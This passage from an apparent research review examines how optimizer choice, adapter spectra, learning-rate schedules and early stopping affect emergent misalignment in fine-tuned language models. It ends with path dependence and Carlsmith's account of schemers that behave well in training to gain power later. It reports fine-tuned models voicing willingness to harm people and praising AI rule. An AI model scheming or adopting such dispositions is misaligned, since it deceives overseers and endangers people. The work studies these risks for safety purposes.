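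A similar comparison looks feasible for language models, because *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results from reinforcement learning with SGD instead of the usual AdamW.

### The emergent misalignment sweep

The most direct evidence on how optimizers affect broad dispositions comes from supervised fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the original case, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions.

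In 2026, Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney tested how the optimizer affects this behaviour. They fine-tuned four sizes of the Qwen3 language model with SGD, Adam, Muon and Lion, which uses the sign of an averaged gradient. They used four harmful data sets and two batch sizes, for a total of 128 combinations. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold between optimizers. Muon preserved alignment best and Lion worst.

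Models with lower training loss were generally more misaligned, but models trained with different optimizers still differed substantially in misalignment at the same loss. Learning rate and batch size, by contrast, seemed to affect alignment only through the final loss. The sevenfold figure compares runs without matching them by loss, so part of it probably comes from differences in how well the models fit the training data.

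SGD's place in the ranking is unclear. Jason reports that the SGD runs were more aligned than the others but had far higher losses, which means they had learned less of the harmful data. Muon therefore presumably ranks first only among the optimizers that fitted the data well.

### The spectrum of the adapter

The runs used LoRA, so they trained only an addition to each weight matrix W, called an adapter. Apart from a scaling constant, the new matrix is

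$$W'=W+BA,$$

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The adapter BA therefore has at most r nonzero singular values, and r is called its rank.

Adapters with the same rank and overall size can have very different singular values. An adapter with singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 4. One with 3.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has almost the same sum of squares, but a stable rank of only 1.05. In the sweep, Adam and Lion concentrated the change in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. Among these three optimizers, more even singular values went with better alignment.

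Jason connects this to earlier findings that broad misalignment is an easy solution and needs only a few directions. A model can fit insecure code by becoming malicious in general, and one large change might be enough for that. Many smaller changes might fit the code with less effect on other topics.

To test this explanation, the researchers kept the optimizer the same and added a penalty that favors a flatter spectrum. With Adam and Lion, the penalty restored much of the lost alignment while barely increasing training loss. For models trained on insecure code with Adam, it eliminated the emergent misalignment. This is better evidence than the ranking of a few optimizers, because those optimizers may differ in many other ways. But the penalty could have changed more than the spectrum, so the test doesn't prove that the spectrum is the cause.

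The spectrum cannot be the whole explanation. Lion with the penalty was still much more misaligned than Muon. SGD had the most concentrated spectrum, yet the penalty made its alignment worse. The SGD runs are hard to interpret because their loss was high, and Jason notes that plain SGD was also the only one of the four optimizers without anything like momentum.

Muon's result may be related to how it treats structure that examples share. In the source-and-destination task of Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD found a solution that all the pairs shared, while spectral descent did not. The shared solution was useful there, but if "be malicious" is the shared solution to a set of harmful examples, failing to find it would be an advantage. If this explanation is right, SGD should lead to the most emergent misalignment once it fits the data. The sweep can't confirm this because its SGD runs never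 reached a comparable loss.

### LoRA and other limits

The size of the optimizer's effect may depend on whether the model is fine-tuned with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with low-rank LoRA and by training every weight. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when every weight was trained. The lower rate leaves little misalignment for another optimizer to remove.

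The paper also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal signals relative to a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The cosine between the shift and this direction was +0.17 for rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore shifted the signals the opposite way, which no LoRA rank did.

This pattern depends on the data, though. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 24% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the misaligned direction during this training, the rate rose to about 50%. Steering in random directions did not raise it. So intervening on the model's internal directions can help with one data set and do harm with another. The flatter-spectrum penalty might also behave differently outside LoRA.

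*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that misalignment rose with LoRA rank in models that process both images and text, so a higher rank doesn't always mean less misalignment. This is consistent with the explanation based on spectra, because a higher rank lets training use more directions but doesn't make it use them evenly. A higher rank can also help the model fit the harmful data.

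The sweep mostly used the optimizers' default settings, and Adam can behave like several other optimizers if its settings change enough. The sweep also used only supervised training on text that the model had not written. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning too, but whether the optimizer matters there remains untested.

### Schedules and early stopping

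In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for well-aligned solutions by varying the learning rate schedule while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA on risky financial advice. In some runs the learning rate fell smoothly, with or without restarts, and in others it rose and fell in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest gap in alignment on a scale of 0 to 100.

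The largest gap was 19 points with only 24 questions, about 4 with 200 general questions, and about 2 with 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Even the smaller gaps may be overestimates, because picking the largest gap among many pairs favors lucky runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedules didn't produce meaningfully better alignment at similar loss.

This agrees with the sweep, where the learning rate mattered only through the final loss. A schedule changes the step size over time but keeps the optimizer's norm, so there is little reason to expect a different adapter spectrum. The experiment covers only one model and one data set, and it doesn't test whether switching from Adam to Muon would produce a larger gap.

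The two studies use different measures, but this is unlikely to explain the contrast. Suppose aligned answers score 90 and misaligned ones 10. A sevenfold increase in misaligned answers, from 1% to 7%, would then lower the average by only 4.8 points. But the average on the general questions was 34, which on this rough scale means 70% of the answers were misaligned. At that level, a gap of 4 points would be only the difference between 70% and 65%.

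Stopping training earlier can also prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and tested them at several points during training. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to control for the effects of fine-tuning in general. Seven of the runs led to significant misalignment. In five of those, stopping before the misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task.

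A point in training counted as safe if the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so some misalignment could have gone undetected. Early stopping failed when the models were trained on bad medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of its task performance without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because medical advice is closer in meaning than code to the test questions about safety and harm.

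These results show why equal task performance is not enough for a fair comparison of optimizers. If misalignment grows after a model has learned the task, an optimizer that reduces the loss for longer will look more harmful. Single runs are also unreliable, since three of the 12 models became significantly misaligned on insecure code with only one of the two seeds. The sweep reduces this problem by averaging over 32 combinations of model, data and batch size for each optimizer.

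The two groups disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The sweep covered 12 models and found no systematic effect above one billion weights. Its largest model had 235 billion weights, while Schreiber and Goldstein's strongest effect on code came from a model with 671 billion. Differences in the test questions, or the subtraction of the secure-code result, could also contribute to the disagreement.

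Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, and how much depends on the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions. Better choices of settings such as learning rate and batch size cut unsafe responses to harmful requests from 16% to about 5%, while the model remained about as useful. Averaging the weights during training reduced the figure to about 3%. They scored a response as safe if it contained typical words of refusal, so the experiment measures refusal, which is much narrower than a model's goals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) remarked that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate and the optimizer affect safety after fine-tuning.

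### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, what a network learns early strongly affects what it learns later. If the first feature to develop for a task works well enough, no alternative may develop. When path dependence is low, later training replaces early structures, and similar training procedures produce similar models. Hebbar and Hubinger do not take a position on which case is more realistic.

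High path dependence would make the choice of optimizer important, because networks trained with different optimizers learn features in different orders. Two companies that trained the same architecture on the same data might end up with models that have different goals, unless their training procedures also matched closely. But researchers could then check a model's goals midway through training and expect the result to hold at the end. With low path dependence, small changes in the training procedure would matter less, and early checks would be less informative about the model's final goals.

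Low sensitivity to the seed and the starting weights doesn't imply low sensitivity to the optimizer, however. On separable data, GD brings a linear classifier to the same direction from any starting weights, while full-batch Adam can bring it to a different one. Each optimizer could likewise have its own prior over functions. We can therefore distinguish three cases:

| Case | New seed | New optimizer |
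|---|---|---|
| Early training decides the goal | Goal may change | Goal may change |
| All optimizers share one strong bias | Same goal | Same goal |
| Each optimizer has its own strong bias | Same goal | Goal may change |

The maze agents belong in the first row, at least when the line is green, because changing the seed was enough to change what they pursued. Researchers could distinguish the first row from the third by switching optimizers partway through training. If early training decides the goal, the agent should usually keep the goal that the first optimizer favors, but if each optimizer has its own strong bias, the agent should eventually adopt the goal that the second one favors. Tsilivis and colleagues tried this switch in small networks and found that the first optimizer had the larger effect on accuracy, but no one seems to have tested how switching affects goals.

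Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers how training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. He notes that if training strongly favors some kind of final model, perhaps because it is simpler or faster, and can always reach it, then enough training will produce that model regardless of the path. Otherwise, the order in which a model acquires its goals and its understanding of the world can have a lasting effect.

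Carlsmith describes two such paths. In the first, the model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term goal that goes along with high reward. Once it understands that it is in training, it behaves well to protect this goal. The optimizer could influence which goal the model learns first. Carlsmith takes this path seriously but thinks one of its weaker parts is the assumption that the goal would be ambitious and long-term.

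In the second path, the model understands its situation before it has a goal that earns the maximum reward. Training then changes the goal to the nearest one that does. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so one of them may be close to the model's current goal. But earlier training has already pushed the model toward the intended goal, which may be even closer.

Which goal is nearest could depend on the optimizer. Suppose one change of goal requires moving a single weight by 3, and another requires moving 16 weights by 1 each. In Euclidean distance, which GD uses, the lengths are 3 and 4, so the first change is nearer. In the max-norm, which sign descent uses, the lengths are 3 and 1, so the second is nearer. This extends Carlsmith's argument, which he states in terms of SGD. No one knows how many weights such changes would involve in a real model.

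Carlsmith also points out that training moves in small steps, each of which has to increase the reward. Training may therefore be unable to reach a goal that increases the reward only once the model has fully adopted it, even if that goal is nearby. Sign descent takes a full step even when the gradient is tiny, so it could follow a weaker signal than GD, but like GD, it needs a gradient that points the right way.

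### Changed answers and changed goals

In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a model answers a few open-ended questions, such as the eight that Drake and Eberstadt used. Another language model scores each answer, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. These scores can be unreliable. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a set of such evaluations in which many of the answers classified as misaligned didn't seem misaligned.

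Even a correct score only shows what the model said once. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model can have a goal without representing it internally, but it must perform some task well. An agent that avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place meets this standard, but a single hostile answer is not enough to show that a model does.

Langosco and colleagues offer a way to make the distinction precise. They compare how well two hypotheses predict a sequence of actions τ. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is a "device" following a fixed rule. If the first predicts the actions better, they infer which reward the agent pursues from

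$$P(R\mid\tau)\propto P(\tau\mid R)\,P(R).$$

Suppose an agent whose goal is to get the coin misses it in 5% of levels, one whose goal is to reach the end of the level misses it in 80%, and both goals are equally likely beforehand. If the agent misses the coin once, the probability that its goal is to reach the end is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. An answer that praises AI rule is much weaker evidence of a model's goal, because it might come from a model that seeks power or from one that has only learned to talk like a villain. To tell them apart, researchers would need long tasks in which seeking power requires different actions from imitating a villain.

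Internal measurements give some evidence that the change goes deeper than individual answers. Drake and Eberstadt took the misaligned direction from one model and added it to the internal signals of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model fine-tuned on openly harmful data, removing that model's own misaligned direction cut the rate from 21% to 10%. Many of the harmful answers seem to have a shared internal cause, but that cause could just as easily be a style or a character as a goal.

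Misalignment also spreads in a way that suggests something less unified than a goal. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful responses in one of 12 categories, each pairing one of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks with the same topic. For example, a model trained to tutor badly was especially harmful as a tutor, whatever the subject. If it had acquired a general goal of harming people, we might expect it to do harm wherever it could.

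Part of the pattern arises because some prompts, such as a request to summarize a mathematical text, leave little room for harm. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent harmful response, and prompts with more room led to more misalignment. They also found that fine-tuning on good responses from almost any category brought misalignment close to zero. This could mean the change was shallow, but a real goal might be just as easy to remove.

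The optimizer sweep shows that changing the optimizer can change how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers, even at the same training loss. To show that the optimizer changes a model's goals, researchers would have to train agents with different optimizers and observe what they pursue when the goals that training rewarded require different actions.
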